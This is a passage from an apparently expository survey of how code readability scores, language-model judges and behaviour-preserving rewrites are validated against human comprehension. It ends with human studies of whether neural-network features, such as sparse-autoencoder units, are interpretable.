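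Wang and Barr's own model, BTTF, combines 11 measurements in a linear formula. Four are simple properties, such as the number of operators per line and the length of the longest line. Two measure how closely the program's names and structures are related in meaning. The other five use surprisal, which measures how unexpected a piece of code is, given the code before it. Surprisal is −log₂ p, where p is the probability a small language model assigned to that piece, so a probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit and a probability of 1/32 gives 5 bits. Higher values on any of the 11 measurements lower the readability score.

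These are the Spearman correlations for BTTF and three of the alternatives. Each BTTF figure comes from a formula fitted to the other five datasets.

| Dataset | Samples | BTTF | GPT-6.1 Sol | Posnett | Line count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBJP | 17 | 0.869 | 0.759 | 0.500 | −0.590 |
| Buse | 100 | 0.674 | 0.206 | 0.751 | −0.136 |
| Scalabrino | 200 | 0.560 | 0.489 | 0.519 | −0.359 |
| Dorn | 360 | 0.552 | 0.521 | 0.470 | −0.229 |
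| Schnappinger | 304 | 0.633 | 0.646 | 0.606 | −0.571 |
| JetBrains | 119 | 0.540 | 0.604 | 0.324 | −0.279 |
| Average | | 0.638 | 0.537 | 0.528 | −0.361 |

BTTF has the highest average, and its results vary least. It leads GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI language model, by 0.101 (95% interval 0.038 to 0.165).

However, the average gives every dataset equal weight, so the 17 MBJP programs count as much as Dorn's 360 snippets. Wang and Barr created MBJP while developing BTTF. Without it, BTTF averages 0.592, Posnett's formula 0.534 and GPT-6.1 Sol 0.493. Posnett's formula has its own advantage on Buse's ratings, because it was developed on them. Without either dataset, BTTF averages 0.571 on the remaining four, GPT-6.1 Sol 0.565 and Posnett's formula 0.480. The gap between BTTF and GPT-6.1 Sol therefore depends almost entirely on two of the smallest datasets.

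BTTF's test is also less independent than it looks. Wang and Barr set the weights using only the other five datasets, but they acknowledge that they chose the 11 measurements using all six. Their separate test with rewritten code avoids this problem but includes no new human ratings.

Simple measurements account for much of the success. Removing BTTF's four text properties lowers its average from 0.638 to 0.475, and removing only the surprisal measurements lowers it to 0.545. On Schnappinger's dataset of whole Java classes, choosing the class with fewer lines gives 0.571.

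Using more measurements does not automatically make a model more accurate. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, built a model to sort Dorn's 360 snippets into readable and unreadable. It was right 71.7% of the time with 61 measurements and 72.1% of the time with 26 based on Buse and Weimer's work. Accuracy rose to 77.5% when software selected 25 of the 61.

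### Language models as judges

GPT-6.1 Sol rated the code directly to produce its scores in the table. Its correlations range from 0.206 on Buse's ratings to 0.759 on MBJP, and it beat every other method on Schnappinger's and JetBrains' datasets. The correlations for DeepSeek's model, which Wang and Barr tested in the same way, averaged 0.513 and were also lowest on Buse's ratings, at 0.324.

One example of the disagreement is a Buse snippet whose three statements select a row in a table, fetch a program from it and build a menu. The 121 students gave it 2.6 out of 5 on average, which put it in the least readable sixth, but GPT-6.1 Sol gave it 18 out of 20. The model's explanation mentioned a one-letter name, unexplained true-or-false arguments and a very long final call, but these faults barely lowered the snippet's score. Wang and Barr conclude that language models detect some problems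 but give them too little weight.

The students may also have been judging something different from what a language model judges. Buse and Weimer removed context from their snippets and kept the logic simple, so the students had little to judge except names, density and layout. A language model might rate a snippet highly because it recognises what the three statements do. We can't tell from the benchmark which judgement would better predict how quickly or accurately someone understands the code. A good result on one dataset may not carry over to another, so it makes sense to test a language model judge on ratings from the intended kind of reader.

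### Choosing the easier of two snippets

Much of the trouble with absolute scores is that the scale varies between people. Two people may rate the same snippet 3 and 4, or take 40 and 70 seconds to answer the same question about it. De Silva and colleagues tried the easier problem of predicting which of two snippets people find easier to understand, or whether the two are about equal. They combined Scalabrino and colleagues' methods with Buse and Weimer's snippets, for a total of 150 pieces of code and 12,540 human measurements.

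Each model was judged by its relative improvement over the better of two simple baselines, so a model that scores 0.45 against a baseline of 0.30 improves on it by 50%. Models that predicted absolute results improved on their baselines by at most 33.4% on average. Models that predicted which of two snippets was easier beat the baselines in 96.8% of the set-ups, by up to 159.8%. These results are for averages over many readers. Predicting which snippet one particular developer would find easier was harder, and the results varied more.

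Part of this contrast comes from the difference in baselines. When De Silva and colleagues averaged the readers' results, 48 of the 50 methods fell into the "not fully understood" group. A model that always gave that answer would be 96% accurate, so even a perfect model could improve on it by only about 4%. If three answers are equally common, guessing is right a third of the time, and a perfect model would improve on it by 200%. The percentages therefore exaggerate how much easier the paired task is. However, this does not explain why absolute models so often failed to beat their baselines, or why paired models almost always succeeded.

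Comparing pairs also fits how programmers work, because a reviewer usually wants to know whether a change made the code easier to follow. The 38 practitioners surveyed by De Silva and colleagues found both kinds of prediction useful, but preferred comparisons for code review and restructuring. They also wanted an explanation and a suggested improvement along with the prediction.

### A correlation that did not help

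A new measurement can correlate with comprehension without improving predictions of it. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2026) tested one such measurement, warnings from a verifier, in *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction*. A verifier is a tool that tries to prove that a program cannot make certain errors, such as reading past the end of a list. When the code is too convoluted for the proof, the tool may warn about an error that cannot happen. In an earlier analysis of 211 Java methods, code with more of these false warnings tended to be harder for people to understand, with a correlation of 0.23.

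De Silva and colleagues trained six kinds of model on measurements of the code and its readers, then trained them again with the number of warnings added. They used the same 150 snippets and five human measures. The warnings made no significant difference, whether they summed the warnings from all four verifiers or counted each verifier's warnings separately.

A correlation of 0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation, which leaves little room to improve predictions. The models may also have already included most of that information, since long code with many branches tends to be hard for both verifiers and people. Anyone who proposes a new readability measurement should therefore show that adding it to length and the established measurements improves predictions.

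### Code written with an AI agent

In all the studies described so far, people read code that somebody else had chosen. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand code they have just produced with AI. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

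The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the extracts included in some of the questions. Six questions tested whether they could recognise what was in the code, and six tested reasoning, such as what the page would do if a certain line changed. Agent users had built more accurate websites but scored much lower on the questions.

Balepur and colleagues also checked whether the 27 agent users' scores were related to the three measurements in Posnett's formula or to the share of lines with comments. Students understood their code better when its JavaScript file had fewer lines, a lower Halstead volume and a smaller share of comments. The first two results broadly fit Posnett's formula, which usually gives short code with low volume a good score. This is rare evidence that such measurements relate to what people know about the code as well as to their opinions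 of it.

This result is still weak evidence about the code itself. Balepur and colleagues call the analysis exploratory because of the small sample. Each student had different code, so the effects of a student's skill are hard to separate from the effects of the code. Students who knew more about web programming scored much better on the questions, and they may also have steered the agent towards shorter programs. Some of the questions asked which functions existed in the code, and a short program gives people less to remember.

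The result for comments is even less certain. Several students said comments helped them see where to add new features, but one of them added that the whole program was still hard to understand without a full review. An agent may also comment most heavily when it writes a lot of code for someone who reads very little of it. Wang and Barr tried 12 measurements of comments for BTTF, and the best ranked only 44th among their candidates. This evidence does not justify advising people to delete comments.

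### Why the studies disagree

Most of these experiments use few code snippets, and the median for comprehension experiments is nine. With nine snippets, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about −0.25 to 0.87. With 50, the interval is 0.26 to 0.68. In Muñoz Barón and colleagues' analysis, correlations with time ranged from −0.03 to 0.94. Much of that spread could come from the small number of snippets, even if the true correlation were the same in every experiment. Recruiting more readers makes each snippet's average more precise, but the correlation remains imprecise when there are few snippets.

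Length can account for almost all of a correlation. Suppose a complexity score has a correlation of 0.5 with reading time and 0.8 with length, and length has a correlation of 0.6 with time. A partial correlation estimates what remains among snippets of equal length:

(0.5 − 0.8 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.6²)) = 0.02 / 0.48 ≈ 0.04

Almost nothing remains of the original 0.5. Real data can come close to these conditions. In Peitek and colleagues' 16 programs, line count correlated with both cyclomatic complexity (tau = 0.57) and data flow (tau = 0.59). The researchers had tried to vary the scores independently, but each program had to fit on the scanner's screen and take less than a minute to understand.

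Whether a score tracks understanding also depends on the task. Muñoz Barón and colleagues describe a study of students' answers in a Java exam. Cyclomatic complexity and nesting correlated with how well the students traced code, but not with how well they explained its purpose in plain English. This makes sense, because tracing a program requires following its branches, while someone explaining it may recognise a familiar pattern. A score can therefore correlate with one measure of understanding and not another without either experiment being wrong.

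Understanding also depends on the reader. An Android developer may easily follow a method that baffles a Java programmer who has never written an Android app. When a study includes both kinds of reader, their disagreement weakens the correlation between their results and any score that measures only the code.

### How large a correlation each use needs

The correlation needed to trust a score depends on how the score will be used and how serious a mistake would be. The figures below show what Spearman correlations mean for two practical tasks, assuming that the scores and the human results both follow bell curves.

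| Correlation | Pairs in the right order | Snippets flagged as the hardest tenth that really are |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.64 | 73% | 43% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 70% |

At 0.3, a score is too unreliable for decisions about individual functions. It might still be useful as one of several measurements in a larger model, if it adds information the others lack.

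The best readability scores now correlate with human ratings at 0.5 to 0.65, so a team could use them to choose which functions to review first. More than half of the flagged functions would not be among the hardest tenth, but checking them takes only a few minutes, and the reviewer would still find three to four times as many hard functions as by picking at random. The score would be a poor reason to reject a programmer's change or rewrite working code. Even at a correlation of 0.9, three in ten flagged functions would be false alarms, so a person should be able to overrule the score.

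A company that wants to shorten code review should look for a score that correlates with how long people take to understand code, while one that worries about missed errors should look for a score that correlates with how correctly they understand it. There is evidence that cognitive complexity correlates with time, but hardly any that it correlates with correctness.

Averaging over thousands of samples cancels out random errors in a score but not systematic ones, so a weaker score can still mislead when comparing large groups. Ye and colleagues used their rating-based model to compare human and AI-written Python code on 2,735 programming tasks, and found only a slight advantage for the AI code. In the pairs of programs they examined by hand, the less readable human code mostly had poor formatting and missing comments, while the less readable AI code had needless complexity and redundant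 comments. If the model penalises one kind of fault too lightly, the comparison will favour the group that has more of it. This is a real risk for scores that learned from human code. De Silva and colleagues cite an earlier study in which existing readability models agreed poorly with people about AI-generated Java.

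## Testing code scores with rewrites that keep the program's behaviour

Two programs can behave identically but differ greatly in how hard they are to understand. A readability score should therefore fall when a behaviour-preserving rewrite makes a program harder to read, and stay about the same when the rewrite makes no difference to readers.

Comparing unrelated programs mixes the difficulty of the code with the difficulty of the problem it solves. In Peitek and colleagues' brain-scanner study, students found the string program much harder than the hurricane program, but that may be because searching text is a harder task. Two versions of the string program would do the same task, so if similar readers did worse on one version, the task could not be the reason.

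### The procedure and a small example

The test has five steps:

1. Choose the rewrites, such as renaming variables or removing comments.
2. Verify that each rewritten program still behaves like the original.
3. Find out from readers whether each rewrite makes the code harder to understand, easier, or neither.
4. Score the original and the rewritten version.
5. Count how often the score moves in the direction that readers' results predict. When every rewrite makes the code worse, this share is the response rate.

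This Python function converts minutes and seconds into seconds:

```python
def total_seconds(minutes, seconds):
    return minutes * 60 + seconds
```

Replacing every name with a single letter removes most of the clues that the function is about time:

```python
def a(b, c):
    return b * 60 + c
```

Another rewrite keeps the names but writes 60 in hexadecimal, or base 16. A reader now has to work out that `0x3c` means 3 × 16 + 12:

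```python
def total_seconds(minutes, seconds):
    return minutes * 0x3c + seconds
```

A third adds dead code, which never affects the result. Here, 1 is never greater than 2, so the extra assignment never runs:

```python
def total_seconds(minutes, seconds):
    if 1 > 2:
        minutes = 0
    return minutes * 60 + seconds
```

The table gives two scores for each version. For Posnett's formula, every name, number, keyword and punctuation mark counts as a symbol.

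| Version | Cyclomatic complexity | Posnett's probability of being readable |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.86 |
| Single-letter names | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hexadecimal number | 1 | 0.85 |
| Dead branch | 2 | 0.80 |

If all three rewrites make the function harder to read, Posnett's score should fall each time. It falls for the dead branch and very slightly for the hexadecimal number, but rises when the names become meaningless. Renaming leaves the number of lines, symbols and distinct symbols unchanged, so only the entropy of the text can change the score. Single-letter names make the text less varied, which lowers the entropy from 4.12 to 3.73 and so raises the score. Cyclomatic complexity changes only for the dead branch.

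### Checking that the behaviour is the same

Even the renamed function is not equivalent for every caller. Python lets a caller pass arguments by name, as in `total_seconds(minutes=2, seconds=5)`, and that call fails unless someone updates it to use the new names.

Published tools often make mistakes of this kind. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, found 28 publications that used a total of 94 supposedly behaviour-preserving transformations. They ran 39 of these on C and C++ functions, using code that four of the publications had shared. They checked up to 20 results of each transformation by hand and found that 23 of the 39 changed what a function did.

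Hort and colleagues rejected a transformation if it produced even one faulty result, so the 23 rejections out of 39 don't show what share of the rewritten programs were wrong. Some transformations failed because the researchers applied them to code that the tools' makers had not planned for. One tool moved the declaration of a loop counter inside the first of two loops, so the second loop referred to a variable that no longer existed. Another tool, which renamed variables, missed those inside passages of assembly code.

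The weakest check is to parse the new program, which establishes only that its grammar is valid. A parser would accept the function with the missing loop counter, although a compiler would reject it. Other errors get past both. Suppose a program empties an account and reports what was in it:

```python
old_balance = balance
balance = 0
return old_balance
```

The variable `old_balance` is used only once, so a tool might wrongly delete it and return `balance` directly. The new code runs without errors but always returns 0.

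Running both versions on the same inputs would expose this error. In *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?*, van de Wetering, Solovyeva and Castor (2026) compiled their rewritten C++ samples and ran the test suites of the libraries the samples came from. An unchanged program also passes such tests, so passing doesn't show that the code was rewritten. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to make one variable serve several purposes, it returned the original code every time, which passed every test. Tests also cover only the inputs somebody thought to try, and only a proof can cover every input.

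### How people read equivalent versions

Researchers often assume they know which version is harder, but experiments with readers have produced some surprises. Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013), in *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, asked 162 people with some Python experience to predict the output of ten short programs. Each person saw one randomly chosen version of each program. This is one of them, in the Python of the time:

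```python
for i in [1, 2, 3, 4]:
    print "The count is", i
    print "Done counting"
```

Both `print` lines belong to the loop, so the program prints "Done counting" four times. In another version, two blank lines separated the `print` lines. Blank lines have no effect in Python, but in 59% of the answers to this version, people treated the last line as coming after the loop, compared with 15% for the compact version. The researchers found no significant effect of experience on this mistake.

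Buse and Weimer had found that people tend to rate code with more blank lines as more readable. Posnett's formula would also favour the spaced version, because two extra lines add 0.8 to *z* and the entropy hardly changes. A score can therefore rise after a rewrite that makes people misread the program. Reading time would also have been misleading, because people took 55.6 seconds on average to answer for the spaced version and 66.6 for the compact one, although Hansen and colleagues did not report this difference as significant.

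Other changes mattered less than expected, or only to some readers. Most people in a pilot study thought that lining up similar calculations in columns made them easier to read. In the experiment, this didn't make readers faster, but it made them less likely to do additions before multiplications. Defining functions in a different order from their use slowed people down, by an estimated 21 seconds for someone new to Python. Each year of experience reduced the delay by about 7 seconds, so it would disappear after about three years. Of three versions of a program that calculated the areas of two rectangles, people with little Python experience were slowest on the shortest, which stored coordinates as pairs.

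Three of the ten programs had versions that print different outputs. Their behaviour isn't the same, so comparing those versions can't test a score in this way.

A larger body of work concerns "atoms of confusion", tiny patterns that lead programmers to misread code and that can be written more clearly. For example, `V1 = V2++` copies the old value of `V2` into `V1` and then adds one to `V2`, which is clearer as two statements. Dan Gopstein and colleagues took candidate patterns from sources such as winning entries in a contest for unreadable C programs. They then had programmers work out the results of short snippets with and without each pattern. Some patterns raised error rates by as much as 60%, according to van de Wetering and colleagues. Gopstein's team also found one of these patterns every 23 lines on average in 14 large C and C++ projects.

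These patterns are good material for testing scores because readers' mistakes, rather than style guides, show which version of the code is more confusing. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) describes similar effects in Python, where confusing patterns increased visual effort. *Atoms of Confusion in Java* (2021) gave each participant seven snippets, chosen at random with or without a confusing pattern, and also asked how certain they were of their answers, to separate readers who know they are confused from those who have confidently misread the code.

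Indentation can also mislead readers. In languages such as Java, it doesn't affect what a program does, so an `else` block can look as if it belongs to one condition when it belongs to another. *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity* (2024) illustrates confusing and clean code with a misleadingly indented `else` block and a clean version of it. The study compared people's brain responses to the two kinds of code, so it doesn't show how many more mistakes bad indentation causes.

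### Names and deliberate obfuscation

Programmers sometimes obfuscate code, or deliberately make it hard to understand, to protect it from copying. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, tested how well this works on people. They made four obfuscated versions of each of 20 short Python and JavaScript functions and ran the programs to confirm that the outputs matched. Fifty undergraduates each predicted the output of 12 functions, and nobody saw two versions of the same function.

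| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 40.5% |
| Uninformative names | 38.7% |
| Misleading names | 38.0% |
| Scrambled control flow | 34.2% |
| Scrambled control flow and uninformative names | 31.1% |

The order is as expected, but the differences are small for an experiment of this size. With about 120 answers per version, the 9-point drop from the first row to the last has a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 21 points, assuming the answers are independent. A good chance of detecting a real drop that large would require about 400 answers per version. The effect on time was clearer, with students averaging 140 seconds on the original code and about a minute longer on the obfuscated versions.

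The experiment probably understates the value of good names. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the function's own name with a placeholder such as `myFunct`, even in the original version, so that a name like `bubblesort` couldn't give the answer away. The scrambled versions also contained hexadecimal numbers, and some students gave answers such as "0x0", so part of the apparent effect of scrambled control flow may come from the hexadecimal notation.

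In JavaScript, accuracy fell steadily as obfuscation got stronger, but in Python, accuracy on some renamed versions matched or slightly exceeded accuracy on the originals. When names are unhelpful, readers may trace the code carefully instead of guessing, so a rewrite can slow them down without making them less accurate.

### Thirteen rewrites of 200 classes

Wang and Barr applied the method to BTTF, their own readability model, and to several other models. They took 100 Java and 100 Python classes from eight well-known open-source projects, including Spring and Django. A class groups related functions and data, and is usually much longer than the snippets in readability datasets. They applied each of 13 rewrites separately to every original class, so the damage didn't accumulate. Some rewrites had nothing to change in some classes, which left 896 changed versions in Java and 920 in Python.

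The table gives response rates for some of the Java rewrites. Jonathan Dorn's model, published in 2012, includes visual properties of the code. Wang and Barr had to reconstruct it.

| Rewrite | Changed classes | BTTF | GPT-6.1 Sol | Dorn | Posnett |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless short names | 98 | 86.7% | 100% | 63.3% | 18.4% |
| Misleading names | 98 | 96.9% | 100% | 42.9% | 43.9% |
| Hexadecimal numbers | 38 | 94.7% | 42.1% | 18.4% | 26.3% |
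| Dead branches | 86 | 95.3% | 100% | 100% | 40.7% |
| Comments removed | 90 | 94.4% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 18.9% |
| Single-use variables removed | 17 | 70.6% | 64.7% | 88.2% | 0% |
| All 13 rewrites | 896 | 93.8% | 95.5% | 79.8% | 33.5% |

In Python, the overall rates were 87.6% for BTTF, 92.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 68.4% for Dorn's model and 46.0% for Posnett's formula.

The overall rate depends on which rewrites apply most often. The three kinds of renaming and three kinds of inserted code account for 62% of the changed Java classes, and GPT-6.1 Sol is almost perfect on both groups. If each of the 13 rewrites counts equally, GPT-6.1 Sol and BTTF have nearly equal rates, 91.5% and 91.3%.

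Posnett's formula did worse than a coin toss, but some of its failures may be scores that didn't change rather than scores that moved the wrong way, since the test counts both as failures. The formula responded to exactly 40.7% of the Java classes for all three kinds of inserted code, although the inserted text was quite different each time. The other classes' scores probably had no room left to fall. For a long class, the probability is so close to zero that a computer may store the same number before and after the change. Researchers could tell the two kinds of failure apart by counting ties separately and by comparing *z* instead of the final probability.

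A score can also have a high response rate for the wrong reason. BTTF doesn't measure comments directly, yet it responded to 94.4% of the Java classes whose comments were deleted. Wang and Barr explain that deleting lines of comments raises the average number of operators per line, which BTTF penalises. Deleting a copyright notice would therefore have the same effect as deleting a helpful explanation, and adding lines of nonsense would improve the score.

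Wang and Barr used rules to keep rewrites safe, such as avoiding names already in use, but the only validation they describe is a parsing check. A few broken programs would hardly change the response rates of scores that never run the code, but they would matter much more if someone asked readers what the same programs do.

No readers judged the rewritten classes, so the assumptions about which rewrites make code more or less readable come from earlier research. The assumption seems safe for misleading names. It is weaker for single-use variables, because deleting one can make code clearer. Many programmers would prefer `return x + 1` to storing the sum in `result` and then returning `result`. The low response rates for this rewrite may partly reflect cases where the score was right because deleting the variable didn't make the code harder to read.

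### Passing one test and failing the other

A score can have a high response rate without correlating strongly with Buse's ratings, and vice versa. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest overall response rate in the table but a correlation of only 0.206, while Posnett's formula had the lowest response rate and a correlation of 0.751.

To match the ratings, a score has to rank snippets that do unrelated things. Length and density, which Posnett's formula measures, can get much of that ranking right. A rewrite test instead requires the score to reflect changes within one program, and sometimes only the meaning of the names has changed. A language model can easily detect that, even if it gives too little weight to faults such as long lines.

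The same split appears when Wang and Barr remove parts of BTTF. Removing the four simple text properties lowers its average correlation with ratings the most, but BTTF still responds to 88.3% of the changed Java classes. Removing the surprisal measurements lowers the correlation less, but the response rate drops to 73.5%.

Agreement with ratings matters more than the response rate for choosing which functions to review first, but less for judging an edit. Neither result shows that the score tracks comprehension, because Buse's ratings are opinions and nobody tested how well readers understood the rewritten classes.

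### Rebuilding a program from its explanation

Researchers can test whether a language model can explain a program well enough for somebody else to rebuild it, instead of asking the model for a rating. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) bases a score called LINT on this idea. One copy of a language model explains a program in plain language. A second copy is given only the explanation and a description of the programming language, and writes a new program. The score measures how closely the new program's behaviour matches the original's, usually on a scale from 0 to 1.

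To keep the explanation from restating the code, the instructions forbid line-by-line description and programming jargon. A third copy of the model checks for jargon and requests another explanation if it finds any. The second copy makes five attempts, and the best one counts.

Bashir and colleagues first tried LINT with GPT-4 on ten problems in C, such as calculating square roots and playing tic-tac-toe. The score was 1.0 for the ordinary programs, because the model rebuilt all of them correctly, and 0.0 for obfuscated programs that solved the same problems. The two groups were easy to separate, since the obfuscated programs were winning entries in the contest for unreadable C. The obfuscated programs were also written independently rather than by rewriting the ordinary ones, so the two groups could differ in method as well as style.

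The second trial used programs that play a strategy game, 20 written by software and 10 by people. The researchers added lines that had no effect on play, then measured how often the rebuilt program chose the same action as the original.

| Programs | No added lines | Some added lines | More added lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by software | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| Written by people | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

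The scores fall as more useless code is added, as intended. But for the programs written by software, another program picked at random from the same 20 matches 0.733 of the original's actions. With 23 useless lines added, the explanation did no better than a random pick. Meaningful scores on this scale run from about 0.73 to 1, so 0.85 is a weaker result than it looks.

The validation also assumes that obfuscated programs are harder to interpret. Few would dispute this for the contest entries, but it is less certain that 23 useless lines would leave a human reader doing no better than guessing, since a person might recognise them as padding and skip them. Bashir and colleagues did not test people, and they say that user studies should remain the gold standard. They add that the model may know more about strategy games than the people a program is meant for, and they advise against using LINT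 as an optimisation target.

### Language models' own difficulties with rewrites

A rewrite can lower a score such as LINT by confusing the language model, even if it would not confuse a person. Van de Wetering and colleagues tested language models on C++ code with and without atoms of confusion. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.3, correctly predicted the output of all five samples with ordinary numbers but only two of the five with re-encoded numbers. The models misread octal (base 8) numbers as decimal. In C++, a leading zero marks a number as octal, so `013` means 11.

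Several patterns known to confuse people, including `V2++` and unclear operator precedence, caused the models no extra mistakes, though with five samples per pattern the experiment could detect only large effects. The models' written explanations were almost always correct with or without the pattern, except that accuracy fell to 90% for re-encoded numbers. A score based on explanations might therefore miss a rewrite that leads people to predict the wrong output.

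In Wang and Barr's test, GPT-6.1 Sol lowered its score for only 42.1% of the Java classes with hexadecimal numbers. The two studies used different number systems and models, but both give reason for caution about using a language model to judge encoded values.

Abdelsalam's team found that confusing code raises a model's perplexity, a measure based on surprisal, in the same places where readers' brain responses increase. This is some evidence that people and models have trouble with the same parts of code, and it supports using surprisal as one ingredient of a score. It doesn't show that a model's answers can replace readers' answers, because a model can assign a low probability to a piece of code and still work out its result.

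Some evidence that language models are fragile may reflect how the tests were scored. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, had nine models predict the outputs of Python programs before and after five kinds of rewrite. They report drops of up to 70 percentage points when they unrolled loops, which means writing out the last repetitions separately. Nearly every model, from weak ones to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, kept about 30% of its original success rate. Models of such different ability are unlikely to fail in the same proportion. This suggests that only some programs had loops to unroll, and that the study counted the rest as failures.

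Renaming applies to almost any program, so its results are easier to interpret. On one set of programming-contest problems, GPT-5.2 went from 97.1% to 98.5% when variables were given random names, while Gemini 3 fell from 100% to 68.1%. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska tried up to two renamed versions of each program, which gave the models an extra chance to be right. That may explain the small gains, but it can't explain Gemini's fall. Two models that did almost equally well on the original code could therefore give quite different scores to the same renamed program.

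Language models can also react too little to changes in code. In *An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models in Understanding Code Semantics*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2024) tested models of that time, including GPT-3.5, on changes that either altered or preserved a program's behaviour. The models were better at ignoring harmless changes than at noticing important ones. In one example, a function called `belowZero` checked whether an account balance ever became negative. After the researchers deleted the check, a small model still wrote that the function looked for a total below zero, relying heavily on the name. Anyone who scores code by how well a model explains it should therefore also test the code with the names removed.

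### Crude damage and ordinary edits

Wang and Barr acknowledge that garbled names, inserted code and squashed layout make the worse version obvious, which favours language models. Few programmers would submit such code for review. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (2024), Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues had ten developers judge more than a thousand behaviour-preserving changes to real Java programs. The developers considered 58.8% of the changes natural and 19.3% unnatural. One unnatural change renamed the variable `val1` to `b5saeqw1`. Adding the unnatural changes to tests of automatic bug-repair tools altered which tools appeared more reliable. Unnatural changes could distort tests of readability scores in the same way.

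The response rate also doesn't measure how far a score falls. A drop from 80 to 79.9 counts as much as a drop from 80 to 10, so a score could have a perfect response rate and still fall further for one hexadecimal number than for a class full of misleading names. Researchers could check this by renaming one variable, then five, then all of them, and comparing each fall in the score with the extra time readers take or the extra errors they make.

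All 13 of Wang and Barr's rewrites are supposed to make code worse, so a faulty score that fell after any edit would get a perfect result. To catch such a score, a test also needs edits that readers don't notice or that help them, such as replacing a name with an equally good synonym or replacing `V1 = V2++` with its clearer equivalent.

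## Testing whether people understand the parts of a neural network

To understand a feature, a person has to work out what the inputs that activate it have in common. Suppose a feature in an image-recognition network responds to bicycle wheels. Researchers could show someone nine photographs that activate it strongly, then ask them to do one of three things:

- predict which of two new photographs will also activate it
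- click on the part of a new photograph where it responds
- describe it in words.

The first two tasks resemble predicting a program's output, because the network supplies the right answer. Describing a feature is more like summarising code, since somebody has to judge the description.

Another kind of task tests whether people can predict the whole network's output for new inputs. If they can, the network is simulatable. By this standard, an explanation is useful if it improves their predictions.

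Barez and colleagues recommend two more tasks, in which people see a model's mistakes and identify the cause or propose a fix. They warn that studies with people are expensive, and that an explanation may make sense to interpretability researchers but not to experts in the subject the model works on, or the other way round.

### Ratings in place of tasks

Many researchers skip the task and ask raters whether a feature looks interpretable. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) used ratings to compare a new type of SAE with the standard one. The raters saw 342 features from two language models in random order, mostly without knowing which SAE each came from. They wrote an explanation if they could find one and marked each feature as interpretable, maybe interpretable or uninterpretable.

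With these marks counted as 2, 1 and 0, the new SAEs scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26. The team concluded only that the new features were at least comparable. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) describes a similar study with 81 SAEs of three types, which five raters found about equally interpretable.

Ratings do reflect larger differences. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), online workers rated the interpretability of neurons and features from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 32.6 and random SAE features 52.8. Features from one circuit, a group of features that work together on a task, averaged 81.5.

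A rater never has to predict anything, so a wrong explanation can go unnoticed. Suppose the 20 passages that activate a feature most are all about football, but the feature also responds more weakly to court cases. A rater would probably write "football" and mark the feature as interpretable. New passages about court cases would expose the mistake. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), in which two authors rated 30 features per SAE, acknowledges this risk of overconfidence and also warns that raters can miss a real but abstract pattern.

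Researchers still use ratings. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two language models rated images meant to illustrate 100 features. Most of the evidence comes from image networks, probably because people can take in a photograph much faster than a passage of text. Studies that ask people to make predictions about language models are harder to find. In one, from *C²R* (2026), three people each made 450 predictions about when features of a small Google model would be active.

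### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced a forced-choice task for single units of an image network. Participants see up to nine images that activate a unit strongly and up to nine that activate it least. Alongside these are two new photographs, one that activates the unit strongly and one that hardly activates it. Participants have to pick the one that activates it strongly, and guessing would be right half the time.

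The researchers tested a popular kind of explanation, synthetic images that software generates to activate a unit as much as possible. Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic examples and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs. The photographs also made them faster and more confident. With no examples, they were right about 50% of the time. People who knew this kind of network did no better than people who didn't, although only 33 people took part in the two experiments.

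Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the task to test whether larger networks are easier to understand. They tested nine networks, with at least 63 online workers for each. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on between 1 million and 400 million images.

When the examples were photographs, participants averaged about 80% on every network. They did no better on larger networks or on networks trained on larger datasets. They did slightly worse on two recent designs than on GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, though most differences between networks were not significant.

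The 80% also came from the easiest version of the task, in which the new photographs produced the most extreme activations the researchers could find. Accuracy fell sharply when they used photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activation instead, and almost to chance with synthetic examples. A person who can recognise a unit's strongest examples may therefore understand little of what it usually does.

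Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would have taken more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. The team later developed an automated version.

### Right answers without understanding

Participants can sometimes answer a forced-choice question by elimination, with no idea what the unit responds to. If the least activating images show corn, and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, the other must be the answer.

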